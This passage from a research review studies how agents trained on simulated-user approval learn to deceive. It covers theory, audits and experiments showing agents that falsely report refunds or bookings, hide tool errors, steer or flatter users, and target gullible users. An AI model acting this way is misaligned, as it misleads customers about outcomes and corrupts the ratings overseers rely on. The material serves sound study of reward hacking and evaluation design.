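The two outside judges in this study supplied the rewards by scoring each conversation from 0 to 10 for helpfulness. The study therefore supports using simulated users as practice partners but gives no direct evidence about their verdicts. Practice raised the assistant's score in conversations with the role-playing user from 68.5 to 88.5 on a 100-point version of the judges' scale, but people noticed no improvement. So an unrealistic simulated user can mislead training even when someone else does the scoring, and if it also supplies the score, nothing outside the simulation can correct the error.

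### Where the case is strongest

The argument works best when the conversation contains everything the user asked for and the user's taste decides whether it is good, as with a personal statement, a rewritten paragraph or a consoling talk. The user can see the whole result, no one can write an answer key for it, and a separate judge would have to guess the user's preferences.

Some of Suh and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the realistic user had its largest leads over the role-play-trained one in creative writing (12.9 percentage points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). It had no significant lead in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that those tasks tend to have a correct answer, so success depends more on solving the problem than on the exchange with the user.

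Tutoring and travel planning are harder cases. A student can tell that an explanation was confusing but may not notice that it was wrong. A traveller knows whether a plan suits them, but not whether the hotel has a free room.

The argument mostly fails for the kettle and the lamp. The outcome can be checked in a database, the shop has a stake as well as the customer, and the customer can't see whether the refund went through. The simulated customer's rating would still reflect rude or muddled service, but an agent rewarded on that rating may also learn to announce refunds it never made.

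## Judging success from claims that cannot be checked

When the shop's agent writes that it has refunded the card, that message is the simulated customer's only evidence of the refund. The customer can ask a follow-up question, but the answer also comes from the agent.

Agents sometimes make false reports even when nobody has trained them to please a customer. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that when a tool fails, agents assert a value they don't have, or invent a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. This happened mostly when the tool's response didn't indicate the failure, and adding one sentence to the prompt cut the dishonesty about tenfold. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tested 11 voice agents over 3,300 simulated phone calls, a conservative review found at least 27 clear mismatches between what an agent announced and what its tool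 log showed. Ten of the 11 agents had at least one. The mismatches found were few, but reinforcement learning can make a rare behaviour more common if the reward favours it.

### When the refund tool fails in 30% of episodes

Suppose the refund tool fails in 30% of episodes and the agent can't repair it. An honest agent reports the failure when it happens. A lying agent tries the tool and writes "done" whatever the result. An idle agent writes "done" without trying the tool. The customer's verdict is their probability, from 0 to 1, that the refund went through.

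| Agent | Average verdict of a user who believes every "done" | Average verdict of a user who knows the agent's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Lying | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Idle | 1.0 | 0 |

The trusting user gives 1 to every "done" and 0 to every admitted failure, so lying raises the agent's average from 0.7 to 1.0 without producing any more refunds. The informed user knows that the lying agent's "done" is true 70% of the time and gives it 0.7 in every episode. The honest agent gets 1 in 70% of episodes and 0 in the rest, which also averages 0.7.

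A simulated user is usually frozen during training, meaning that only the agent's weights change, and it has no memory of earlier episodes. A real customer might stop believing a shop after two missing refunds, but a frozen simulator responds to false claims of success the same way no matter how many the agent has made, so the agent continues to be rewarded for lying.

Making the frozen user more sceptical doesn't solve this. Let q be its average verdict on "done" and a its average verdict on an admitted failure. The lying agent earns q and the honest agent earns 0.7q + 0.3a, so:

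gain from lying = 0.3(q − a)

If a is 0 and the developer lowers q from 1 to 0.7, the lying agent's average falls to 0.7, but the honest agent's falls to 0.49. The lying agent loses its advantage only if q is no higher than a. But then the agent gets no more reward for reporting a refund than for reporting a failure, even when the refund is real.

Updating the simulated user between rounds of training also helps less than the table suggests. Suppose the agent succeeds in 70 of 100 episodes and reports "done" in all of those and in half of the 30 failures. Then 70 of its 85 "done" reports are true, and a user who knows this rate gives each "done" about 0.82 and each admission of failure 0. When GRPO compares attempts at the same task, a false "done" therefore still gets a higher reward than an admission. Lying does lower the user's trust, but this reduces the reward for every later "done",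 including the true ones, and GRPO doesn't attribute that reduction to the attempt that caused it. The update also requires someone to find out how often "done" is true, and a developer with that information could use it in the reward directly.

### True return and apparent return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed the general problem. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of episodes and the training procedure infers a reward from their choices. Write h for the full history of an episode, including everything the evaluator doesn't see. The model then has four parts:

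- G(h) is the true return, the total value of what happened.
- O(h) is the observations, the part of the history that the evaluator sees.
- B(h′ | o) is the belief, the probability the evaluator gives to each possible history h′ after observing o.
- G_obs(h) is the apparent return, the value the evaluator expects given those observations: the sum of B(h′ | O(h)) × G(h′) over all h′.

A policy is an agent's way of choosing actions. J is a policy's average true return, and J_obs is its average apparent return. Training on the evaluator's feedback raises J_obs.

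An evaluator can be wrong in two directions:

- overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

In the refund example, a completed refund is worth 1, an admitted failure 0, and a false "done" −1, because the customer waits for money that isn't coming. With the trusting user, the honest agent has J = J_obs = 0.7. The lying agent has J = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 but J_obs = 1.0. The user overestimates the return of each failed episode by 2, so the lying agent's average E⁺ is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

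Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing a policy with a reference policy. Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher average E⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference. The lying agent fits this definition, with the honest agent as the reference. Overjustification means that the policy has a lower average E⁻ and a lower J than the reference. Suppose an agent has completed a task and can report this with either a short "done" or a long, genuine system log. A doubtful customer gives the short message only a 50% chance of being true but believes the log, which is tedious enough to reduce the value of the episode from 1 to 0.8. The short message has an apparent return of 0, because the customer thinks it is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. The log has an apparent return of 0.8, so the agent learns to send it. This removes the customer's underestimation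 but reduces the real value by a fifth.

Theorem 4.5 of the paper concerns a policy π* that is best by J but not by J_obs, and a policy π_obs that is best by J_obs but not by J. If the history fully determines the observations, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. The proof is short:

1. G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻ in every episode, so J_obs − J equals average E⁺ minus average E⁻.
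2. π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so its average E⁺ minus its average E⁻ must be larger.
3. Therefore either its average E⁺ is higher or its average E⁻ is lower.
4. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation. A lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

The link to RLHF also assumes that the evaluator chooses between episodes with a probability that depends on the difference in G_obs, and that the training procedure has unlimited comparisons and finds the best policy for the reward it infers. The evaluator's belief must also depend only on the observations, not on knowledge of the policy. (An ideal reasoner who knew the policy would have J_obs = J, as in the last column of the table.) For people, these assumptions are strong idealisations. A frozen simulated user fits the assumption about belief rather well, and if it rates episodes instead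 of comparing them, the training procedure has no reward to infer.

The theorem doesn't show how large the distortion will be or whether a particular training run will lead to it. It also applies only if the true return G includes honesty. If G only counts refunds, the lying agent does as well as the honest one because it completes as many.

Lang and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. Installing a graphics driver earns 1, and installing a second package, CUDA, adds 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 if the failure appears in the log and 5 + r if the agent suppresses the error message. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator assigns probability p to a hidden failure and otherwise assumes the agent never tried to install it. If CUDA is likely enough to install that trying is worthwhile, suppressing errors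 earns the most whenever p < 5/(5 + r). With r = 5, an evaluator who assigns a hidden failure a probability below one half will train the agent to hide errors. In the researchers' simulations, the agent switched to hiding errors exactly at the predicted threshold.

A more suspicious evaluator can cause the opposite fault. If installing CUDA rarely works, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But the evaluator marks down a log with no CUDA output, so the agent makes a visible attempt that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

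### Claims as part of the state

In the software example, the agent can hide an error but can't write a false success message into the log. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out agents that report outcomes directly, such as one that manages your savings and assures you they are growing. Observations in their model depend only on the state of the environment. The model therefore omits the main problem in customer service, where an agent can tell the user that a task succeeded when it didn't.

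The model can cover claims if the state includes the conversation. Each state is then a pair (d, m), where d is the database and m is all the messages so far. A refund command changes d, a message changes m, and the user observes m. The state still fully determines the observations, and there are still finitely many states if messages have a maximum length. The proof then works unchanged, provided G assigns a value to false messages as well as to missing refunds.

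This version gives the agent much more freedom than the software log does. The agent can write whichever messages produce the highest apparent return, regardless of what the database contains, so the user's observations may carry no information about the refund.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, relax the original model's assumption that people assign probabilities to entire histories, which they consider unrealistic. In their model, people judge features, such as whether the refund went to the right card, and the apparent return is a weighted sum of how strongly they believe each feature is present. Observations can depend on the agent's actions, so the model covers messages without adjustment. It also allows an evaluator to see everything and still misjudge a feature, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct.

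*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also includes actions and restates the theorem as an inequality. If a worse policy looks best, its evaluation error, J_obs − J, must exceed that of the truly best policy by at least the difference in their true values. In the refund example, the extra error is 0.6 and the difference in true value is 0.3.

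*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences between its behaviours. Telling a simulated customer in its brief that the shop's agent is reliable may have a similar effect, though the experiment was on people.

### Satisfaction and success in GAUGE

Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon measured how well ratings indicate task success. Their audit, GAUGE, covers 25 agent configurations built from six developers' models, most of them run at two temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). The agents attempted retail and airline tasks from τ²-bench while Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. The audit used τ²-bench's own checks to determine which of the 3,691 resulting conversations had succeeded.

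Language models then rated each conversation from 1 to 7 in two ways. A satisfaction rater saw only the messages, not the tool calls or the task, and answered as a shopper describing how the chat felt. A policy-aware judge saw the messages, the tool calls and the customer's goal, and was instructed to put company policy first and resolving the task second. Three people also rated 150 conversations.

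Bodhwani and colleagues use the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a rating separates successes from failures. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful conversation has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and below 0.5 means failures tend to get the higher ratings.

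| Rater | Evidence | Failed, all conversations | Failed, those rated 5 or more | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | Messages | 57.3% | 57.5% | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction rater | Messages | 40.2% | 32.7% | 0.49 |
| Policy-aware judge | Messages, tool calls and goal | 40.2% | 20.0% | 0.73 |

The people rated 40 conversations as satisfactory, but the agent had failed the task in 23 of them. They were satisfied with 27% of the failures (23 of 86) and 27% of the successes (17 of 64). They agreed well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. So the ratings reflected something consistent about the conversations, but not whether the agent had done the task. Ratings for respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return did not indicate success any better.

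The averages for whole agents show the same problem. One configuration of Qwen3-32B completed 37% of its tasks and got 5.60 out of 7 from the satisfaction rater. GPT-5.4, at its lower temperature, completed 77% and got 5.56.

In one retail conversation, a customer asked the agent to change all their pending T-shirt orders to a particular shirt. The agent reported that both modifications were complete, but it had left one pending order unchanged. The human raters gave it 5.5 on average. The satisfaction rater and the policy-aware judge both gave it 7, although the judge could see the tool calls. Twelve of the 13 expected calls were correct, and a missing call is harder to notice than a wrong one.

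### What the human raters saw

The three people read only the messages a customer would see. They were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned that an agent can be pleasant to deal with without solving the problem. Nobody asked them whether the task had succeeded. The result is therefore good evidence against using satisfaction as a measure of success, but it doesn't show how well people can spot a failure when they look for one.

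Like GAUGE's satisfaction rater, the raters didn't have the task, so they had less information than a simulated customer normally does. A customer with a brief knows about the lamp as well as the kettle, and can object if the agent never mentions the lamp. A simulated user that judges its own conversation might therefore catch more omissions than these raters did, but it would be no better at catching a false claim about the refund.

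With only 40 conversations, 23 of them failures, a 95% confidence interval for the satisfied-but-failed rate runs from about 42% to 71%, so satisfaction could be moderately informative or moderately misleading. The 57.5% rate also depends on the overall failure rate in Bodhwani and colleagues' stratified sample, which was 57.3%. If only 10% of the conversations had failed, an equally uninformative rating would give a satisfied-but-failed rate of about 10%. Only the comparison with the base rate, therefore, might carry over to other settings.

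The 150 conversations also appear to come from a separate set, in which a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran in 12 configurations. Four of these were deliberately weakened, for example by cutting the agent off after six steps. The six-step agent completed no tasks, yet people gave it an average of 4.64, higher than any of the three configurations meant to be good (4.15, 4.15 and 3.24). Its conversations stopped partway through, while the agent still seemed helpful. A customer still waiting for an answer would notice this, so the case differs from a false claim of a refund.

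Some of the mismatch has causes other than hidden tool calls. When policy requires a refusal, an agent that correctly refuses may pass but leave the customer unhappy. τ²-bench also inherited faulty answer keys from the original airline tasks, so some recorded failures may be successes. Such errors would tend to weaken the relationship between any rating and the recorded result.

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that an evaluator's reliability depends on its access to evidence, not its capability. Access to evidence probably explains much of the difference between 0.49 and 0.73, but the two raters also answered different questions. The message-only rater described how the chat felt, while the judge with tool calls assessed compliance and whether the task was resolved. Separating the two effects would require asking the message-only rater whether the task succeeded, or asking the judge how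 the chat felt.

The satisfaction rater's approval was weakly related to success. The conversations it approved failed 32.7% of the time, compared with 40.2% overall, perhaps because the better agents were also more pleasant. The policy-aware judge had more evidence but was still unreliable on the sample that people rated, where 30 of the 63 conversations it approved had failed.

Its average scores ranked the 25 agents in almost the same order as the state-based results, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, it scored the worse one higher 31% of the time. GRPO compares attempts by a single agent, which is probably more like comparing agents with similar success rates.

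GAUGE also includes a set of mathematics tutoring conversations, which have no hidden actions. Among 31 conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 were mathematically wrong. One was about a problem in which 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor answered 165 passes instead of 330 and got 10 out of 10. The user could see every step of the working, so the mistaken rating came from a lack of skill or attention, which Lang and Forré's version of the theory allows for.

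### Evidence the user could check

A simulated customer can catch a false refund claim if some of its evidence comes from the order system. The simplest example is a confirmation email, which the shop's software must send automatically when the refund goes through, because an email written by the agent is just another claim. In the model's terms, the automatic email lets the user observe part of d as well as m.

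An account page could show that the agent had also opened a return for a toaster the customer meant to keep, which a confirmation for the kettle would not show. But the simulated user needs a tool to open the page and has to decide to use it. τ²-bench gives its simulated telecom customers a similar tool, a mock phone.

Customers who check only sometimes can still deter lying, provided that they punish it. Suppose the customer checks the account page in a share k of episodes and believes the agent in the rest. An admitted failure scores 0 and a lie that the customer discovers scores −c. When the tool has failed, a lie earns on average:

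(1 − k) − kc

Lying has no advantage over admitting failure when k, the fraction of episodes the customer checks, is at least 1/(1 + c), where −c is the score for a discovered lie. A pass-or-fail verdict gives a discovered lie 0, the same as an honest admission, so the customer has to check every episode. If a discovered lie scores −1, checking half the episodes is enough, and at −4, checking one in five is enough.

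An agent may also be able to weaken the evidence. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies assistants whose actions give a person less information than another available action would. An agent in the shop might turn off email notifications, or say that confirmations take a day to arrive, so that a missing email would not show that the task had failed when the customer judges it.

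### Verdicts after the consequences

Real customers often find out only later whether an agent's claims were true. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' reports of problems with agents, and 10.3% of the reports involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done. One user found out only afterwards that the agent had failed to update one of 15 files. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to confirm that a feature worked. The agent replied that all ten tasks were complete, but the developer then got a database error when using the feature. The developer would probably have given the agent a good rating if asked just before that error.

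In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) have evaluators rate a conversation after seeing its consequences. They distinguish foresight value, the benefit an evaluator expects when the conversation ends, from hindsight value, which takes into account what happens next. The agent's words can raise foresight value without improving the outcome. To avoid waiting for real consequences, Liang and colleagues show evaluators consequences simulated by a world model, which is itself a language model.

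Their main experiment trained shopping assistants. The assistant could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to rely on the assistant to learn which products met it. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, played the customer, compared the conversations to supply the feedback, and served as the world model. The researchers measured the customer's true utility as follows:

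- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

Suppose two televisions have 8K resolution, at $1,000 and $1,600. Buying the dearer one gives a utility of 0.625.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO. In the hindsight runs below, the customer learned only part of the outcome before giving feedback. The satisfaction scale goes from −1 to 1.

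| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Feedback given after simulated outcomes led to less satisfied customers but better purchases. Even using the small model to simulate the outcomes worked fairly well. Liang and colleagues explain that the world model's errors don't encourage lying if they are independent of what the assistant said.

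Two hundred people also tested two assistants, both based on Llama-3-8B, by choosing from a fixed set of questions and reading pre-generated replies. At the end of the conversation, they gave the assistant trained on immediate feedback an average rating of 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the averages became 2.65 and 3.71 respectively, and the rates of regret were 64% and 23%. The immediate ratings therefore barely distinguished two assistants that served people very differently.

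The delay before the user judges success has to be long enough to reveal the outcome. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping after N steps is at most proportional to γ^(N+1), where γ, a number below 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The bound shrinks with every step, but a customer whose refund takes ten days has no new evidence on day two. A simulation can skip ahead to day ten and show the customer a bank statement.

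That statement has to come from the order database. If a world model writes it after reading only the conversation, it may repeat the agent's claim as fact, and the method loses the independence it relies on. In the kettle example, a sound hindsight verdict therefore uses much the same information as a state check. It could still add the customer's view of the service and of how much a missing refund matters to them.

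Hindsight also doesn't reveal every mistake. In Liang and colleagues' study with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the assistant had wrongly talked out of a good purchase would never have found out. Similarly, a customer wrongly told that the shop's policy forbids a refund will see no money arrive on day ten, which is what the agent told them to expect.

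## How agents win approval without completing the task

An agent that falsely reports a refund earns approval because the customer has no evidence beyond the agent's report. Agents can also get a false accept (a verdict of success on a failed task) in other ways, some of which involve no false statement. Checking the agent's claims would not catch those cases.

### Five routes to a false accept

Suppose the returns tool has failed. Neither the kettle refund nor the lamp exchange has gone through, and the simulated customer is about to give a verdict. An honest agent would report the failure. A less honest one might write one of these messages:

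| Route | What the agent might write | Why the simulated customer might accept it |
|---|---|---|
| False report | "Your refund is on its way to your card." | It can't see the order system |
| Steering away | "Are you sure about the black lamp? It can make a room gloomy." | It loses nothing by giving up its goal |
| Flattery | "You've been wonderfully patient, and you're right about our packaging." | Its rating mixes feelings with results |
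| Pressure to confirm | "Please confirm that everything is settled so I can close your case." | It tends to do what a message asks |
| Confusion | Four paragraphs about settlement queues and reversal codes | It doesn't work out what the long answer amounts to |

A false report is the easiest to prove, because anyone with access to the database can show that the refund isn't there. In steering, the agent instead gets the customer to change the request. An agent may properly tell a customer that the black lamp is out of stock, or that store credit arrives sooner than a card refund. Such remarks become steering when the agent makes them instead of reporting a failure. A simulated customer has no real need for the lamp, so unless the brief says how firmly to insist, the model playing the customer may count a pleasant alternative as success.

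Flattery can raise an agent's rating without changing the request or misrepresenting the facts. It probably has the most effect when the developer asks how satisfied the customer is, and the least when the developer asks whether the money is going to the original card.

An agent applies pressure to confirm when it asks the simulated user to say that the task succeeded. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a model playing a customer may follow the agent's. The simulated customer also has to write some reply, so it can't close the chat window and phone the shop as a real customer could.

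An agent can confuse a customer even when it tells the truth. For example, "The reversal remains pending manual adjudication" means that there is no refund yet, but a customer who doesn't work that out may take the detail as a sign of progress.

The evidence for these behaviours is uneven. Researchers have seen agents learn false reports, steering and flattery in training. Current models have also pressured simulated customers, but to make them accept a worse deal, not to get a better rating. It is still mostly conjecture that service agents confuse users with long or jargon-filled replies.

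### Training an agent on failed bookings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to please simulated users in four kinds of conversation. In one, the user wants to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or event tickets. The agent calls a booking tool and gets an error that the user can't see, and it is trained on what it writes next.

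Llama-3-8B-Instruct also writes the user's replies. Under a separate prompt, it rates each of the agent's messages from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers then turn these ratings into thumbs up or down for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, a training method that learns from single responses marked good or bad. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current agent holds a batch of new conversations.
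2. The simulated user's ratings put the conversations in order.
3. The top sixteenth count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. KTO makes the agent's messages in the top group more likely and those in the bottom group less likely.

The updated agent then starts the next round, so a slightly evasive reply that scores well in one round becomes more common in the next, where the agent may produce more evasive versions of it.

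Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had safety training, and at the start it almost never misbehaved in the booking task. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to stop admitting the booking error. Sometimes it told the user that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes it questioned the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In other conversations, it acted as if it had never tried to book and asked for more details.

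Carrying on in this way is a less obvious kind of false report, because the user still thinks nothing has gone wrong. It works particularly well in a short test. These conversations gave the agent only two turns, so they ended before the user asked where the tickets were.

The result appeared with more than one model and training method. Williams and colleagues also saw problematic behaviour rise in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the 27-billion-parameter version. Early runs with a simpler method, which only trained the model to imitate the best-rated conversations, gave similar results. The behaviour also spread between tasks. An agent trained only to advise users on risky choices, such as whether to try gambling, began to lie about bookings too.

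### Why filtering replaced lies with steering

One remedy is to have another model read the conversations and discard the bad ones before training. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for this. In the booking task, the filter stopped the agent from learning to falsely claim success, but the agent learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Some invented ratings show how this can happen:

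| Agent's reply to a failed booking | User's rating | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the booking succeeded | 8 | Discard |
| Raises doubts about the trip | 7 | Keep |
| Admits the error | 3 | Keep |

The filter removes the lie, which would otherwise be the best-rated reply. Of the replies that remain, steering the user by raising doubts, which is also dishonest, is rated highest, and admitting the error is still rated lowest. KTO therefore makes the steering more likely and the admission less likely.

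An agent that raises doubts about the weather after a failed booking is hiding the error from the user, though each sentence of its reply looks harmless on its own. The GPT-4o-mini filter often let such replies through, even though it had access to the tool calls and the error, and its instructions for this task gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

Part of the problem may have been the wording of the filter's main question, which was whether the agent's replies were harmful, problematic or inappropriate. When Williams and colleagues measured the results, they used GPT-4o-mini again but asked it specifically whether the agent was nudging the user not to book, and it did detect steering. A filter with this narrower question might have worked better, though the agent could then have adopted some other behaviour that nobody had thought to ask about.

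The researchers also tried giving the filter a written list of principles, having it score harm from 1 to 5, and using the discarded conversations as thumbs-down examples. No version was clearly the best.

Filtering failed in a different way in two of the other tasks, one involving users who wanted support for a bad habit and the other involving political questions. GPT-4o-mini removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the agent still learned to behave harmfully. Williams and colleagues point out that it was learning from borderline cases that the filter classified as harmless. The best-rated of these got the thumbs up, so each round could still push the agent toward harmful behavior.

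Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the agent's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

### When only 2% of users are susceptible

In the experiments above, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues changed this in the task about bad habits, where the agent plays a therapist. A susceptible minority of users wanted the agent to approve of habits such as overspending, while the rest wanted it to discourage them. The agent saw notes on each user's background, which described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

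With only 2% of users in the susceptible group, the agent learned to encourage the bad habits of those users while giving everyone else proper advice. The reason is clear from the average rating. If p is the share of susceptible users, then:

average rating = p × (rating from susceptible users) + (1 − p) × (rating from the others)

When the agent can tell the groups apart, it can raise each group's term separately. The reply that most pleases a susceptible user is the same whether such users make up 2% or 50% of users. A smaller p may slow learning, because the agent meets susceptible users less often in training, but it doesn't change which reply to them is best.

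If the agent can't tell susceptible users from others, it has to treat everyone alike. Suppose a fraction p of users are susceptible, and encouragement gains g points from each of them and loses l points from each of the others. Encouragement then raises the average score only if p × g is greater than (1 − p) × l. If g and l are equal, more than half of the users would have to be susceptible.

Agents were good at telling susceptible users from others. In a follow-up with equal numbers of each type, the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The agent learned this rule faster than when the notes described some users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" made the model more careful at first. In another version, the opening information was the same for both types, so the agent had to work out the difference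 during the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of the susceptible users and, by mistake, with 20% of the others.

Targeted behaviour is hard to find with general tests. The agent trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxic language, because those tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

A shop's agent has less need to choose which customers to deceive, because none of them can see whether the refund went through. If a developer let some simulated customers open an account page, the agent might learn to lie only to those whose manner suggested that they wouldn't look. Nobody tested this in the booking task, but an agent that can use a favourite colour to choose whom to deceive could presumably use a trusting tone in the same way.

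### Agreement, long answers and human evaluators

The same experiments give the clearest evidence of flattery. In the political task, the agent guessed a user's views from the wording of a question and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the views were. In the therapy task, one trained agent told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that selling medicine from work was a clever plan. But neither task had a database, so the results don't show an agent using compliments to make up for a refund it failed to issue.

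The booking experiment provided little evidence about confusion, because the rater's instructions described long and repetitive replies as bad. Without such an instruction, agents may drift towards longer answers. The nearest evidence is in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model to revise documents with a simulated user. When an off-the-shelf model played the user, the agent's output grew from about 2,470 tokens to 4,000, while its score for matching the target document fell from 32.2 to 26.1. When the researchers first trained the simulator on conversations in which a much larger model played the user, output fell to 2,270 tokens and the score rose to 34.6.

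An unrealistic simulated user can therefore make an agent wordier and worse at its task. But the reward in this experiment was the match with the target document, not the user's approval, so the agent wasn't padding its answers to win approval. Wang and colleagues argue that agents exploit simulators that agree too readily, but they didn't measure how often this happened. On mathematics problems, training with the off-the-shelf simulator raised accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3%.

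People can also mistake wrong answers for right ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports that models trained on human feedback could learn to convince evaluators that their wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. Because the evaluators were real people, a simulator's quirks can't explain the result.

This differs from the failed refund, where the customer has nothing to inspect. An evaluator of a factual answer can read all of it, and misjudges it for lack of time, knowledge or attention. Williams and colleagues expect outside evaluators to be harder to exploit than users, since a model usually has no information about the person who will grade it. They therefore treat Wen and colleagues' result as a conservative estimate of what would happen with real users. This is reasonable when considering only the model's ability to target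 individuals, but someone waiting for their own money may also read a reply more suspiciously than someone paid to grade it.

### Current models that mislead without this training

Newer models still tell customers that failed actions succeeded, even though they have had much more training in honesty and tool use than Llama-3-8B, which is now old and weak. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in October 2026, using a commercial product that simulates a company's software. Each model ran three times on 41 tasks, such as answering a support ticket or escalating a complaint. In most tasks, the system refused every change and returned an explicit message that nothing had changed.

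About 13% of the runs that produced an answer (290 of 2,304) contained a false claim about an action or a record. Every model made at least one. In one task, the agent had to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic that it had done so. The system rejected the correction, but in 10 of 57 runs the agent told the clinic that the record was up to date. In another task, a customer wanted a full refund for an outage, and one model replied that the finance department had approved it, although the model had never contacted that department.

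Sadon and colleagues didn't count a message as a false claim if the agent sent it in the same turn as the change it reported, before it could learn that the change had been refused. Code flagged suspicious runs, and a person made each final decision. The researchers designed the tasks to invite misconduct, so 13% isn't an estimate of how often agents mislead customers in ordinary work.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test that gives agents a reason to lie. It covers 18 models in eight areas of customer service, including retail refunds. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. The main results include only cases where the customer is owed something and the model answered correctly, so a later false statement about it is unlikely to be a mistake.

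In the refund cases, the agent receives a private note saying that cash refunds count heavily against its performance, and that it must avoid issuing one "by any means available". The note doesn't mention lying. In a separate condition, the agent gets direct instructions to deny the refund and invent a reason. The rates of lying differ enormously between models:

| Model | No incentive | Incentive only | Told to lie |
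|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.6% | 43.8% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1% | 52.2% | 85.9% |

(The last two columns are for a customer with medium trust in the agent, and the "No incentive" column is an average over three levels of trust.)

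These lies are meant to serve the company at the customer's expense rather than to win approval, but they can still produce a false accept. In one case, a customer received a charging station without its power adapter and asked for a refund to a Visa card. Llama-3.1-8B wrote in its private reasoning, "I need to issue a refund without giving in to their request." It then invented a rule that customers who were closing their accounts got store credit. The customer was owed the card refund but didn't detect the lie, and a customer who believes such a rule might well rate the service as good.

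Other cases resemble steering and pressure. Grok 4.3 promoted store credit with a bonus and presented the refund the customer was owed as slower. Llama-3.3-70B, which had been instructed to deceive, invented an account review and asked a customer to keep a subscription for one more month. Pressure or delay accompanied 90% of the lies about subscriptions, though that figure pools conversations with and without instructions to lie. None of these agents was trying to get the customer to judge the task a success. An agent could plausibly learn to pressure users into confirming success, but none of these studies has observed this.

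Lies worked much more often when the simulated customer had a trusting personality. The customer could look up the policy, but a trusting one rarely did. Among the 11 models that lied most under incentive alone, an average of 18% of lies succeeded against a distrustful customer and 58% against a trusting one. The agents lied to both about equally often.

### Separating the effects of training and prompting

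Sadon and colleagues tested models that received no reward for pleasing anyone during the test, and the models in KnownLieBench responded to a prompt. Both studies therefore show how finished models behave in a given situation. Developers may have accidentally encouraged this behaviour in earlier training, but neither study can show whether they did. The evidence that rewarding approval causes deception comes from comparing models before and after such training, as in the booking task and Liang and colleagues' experiment with shopping assistants.

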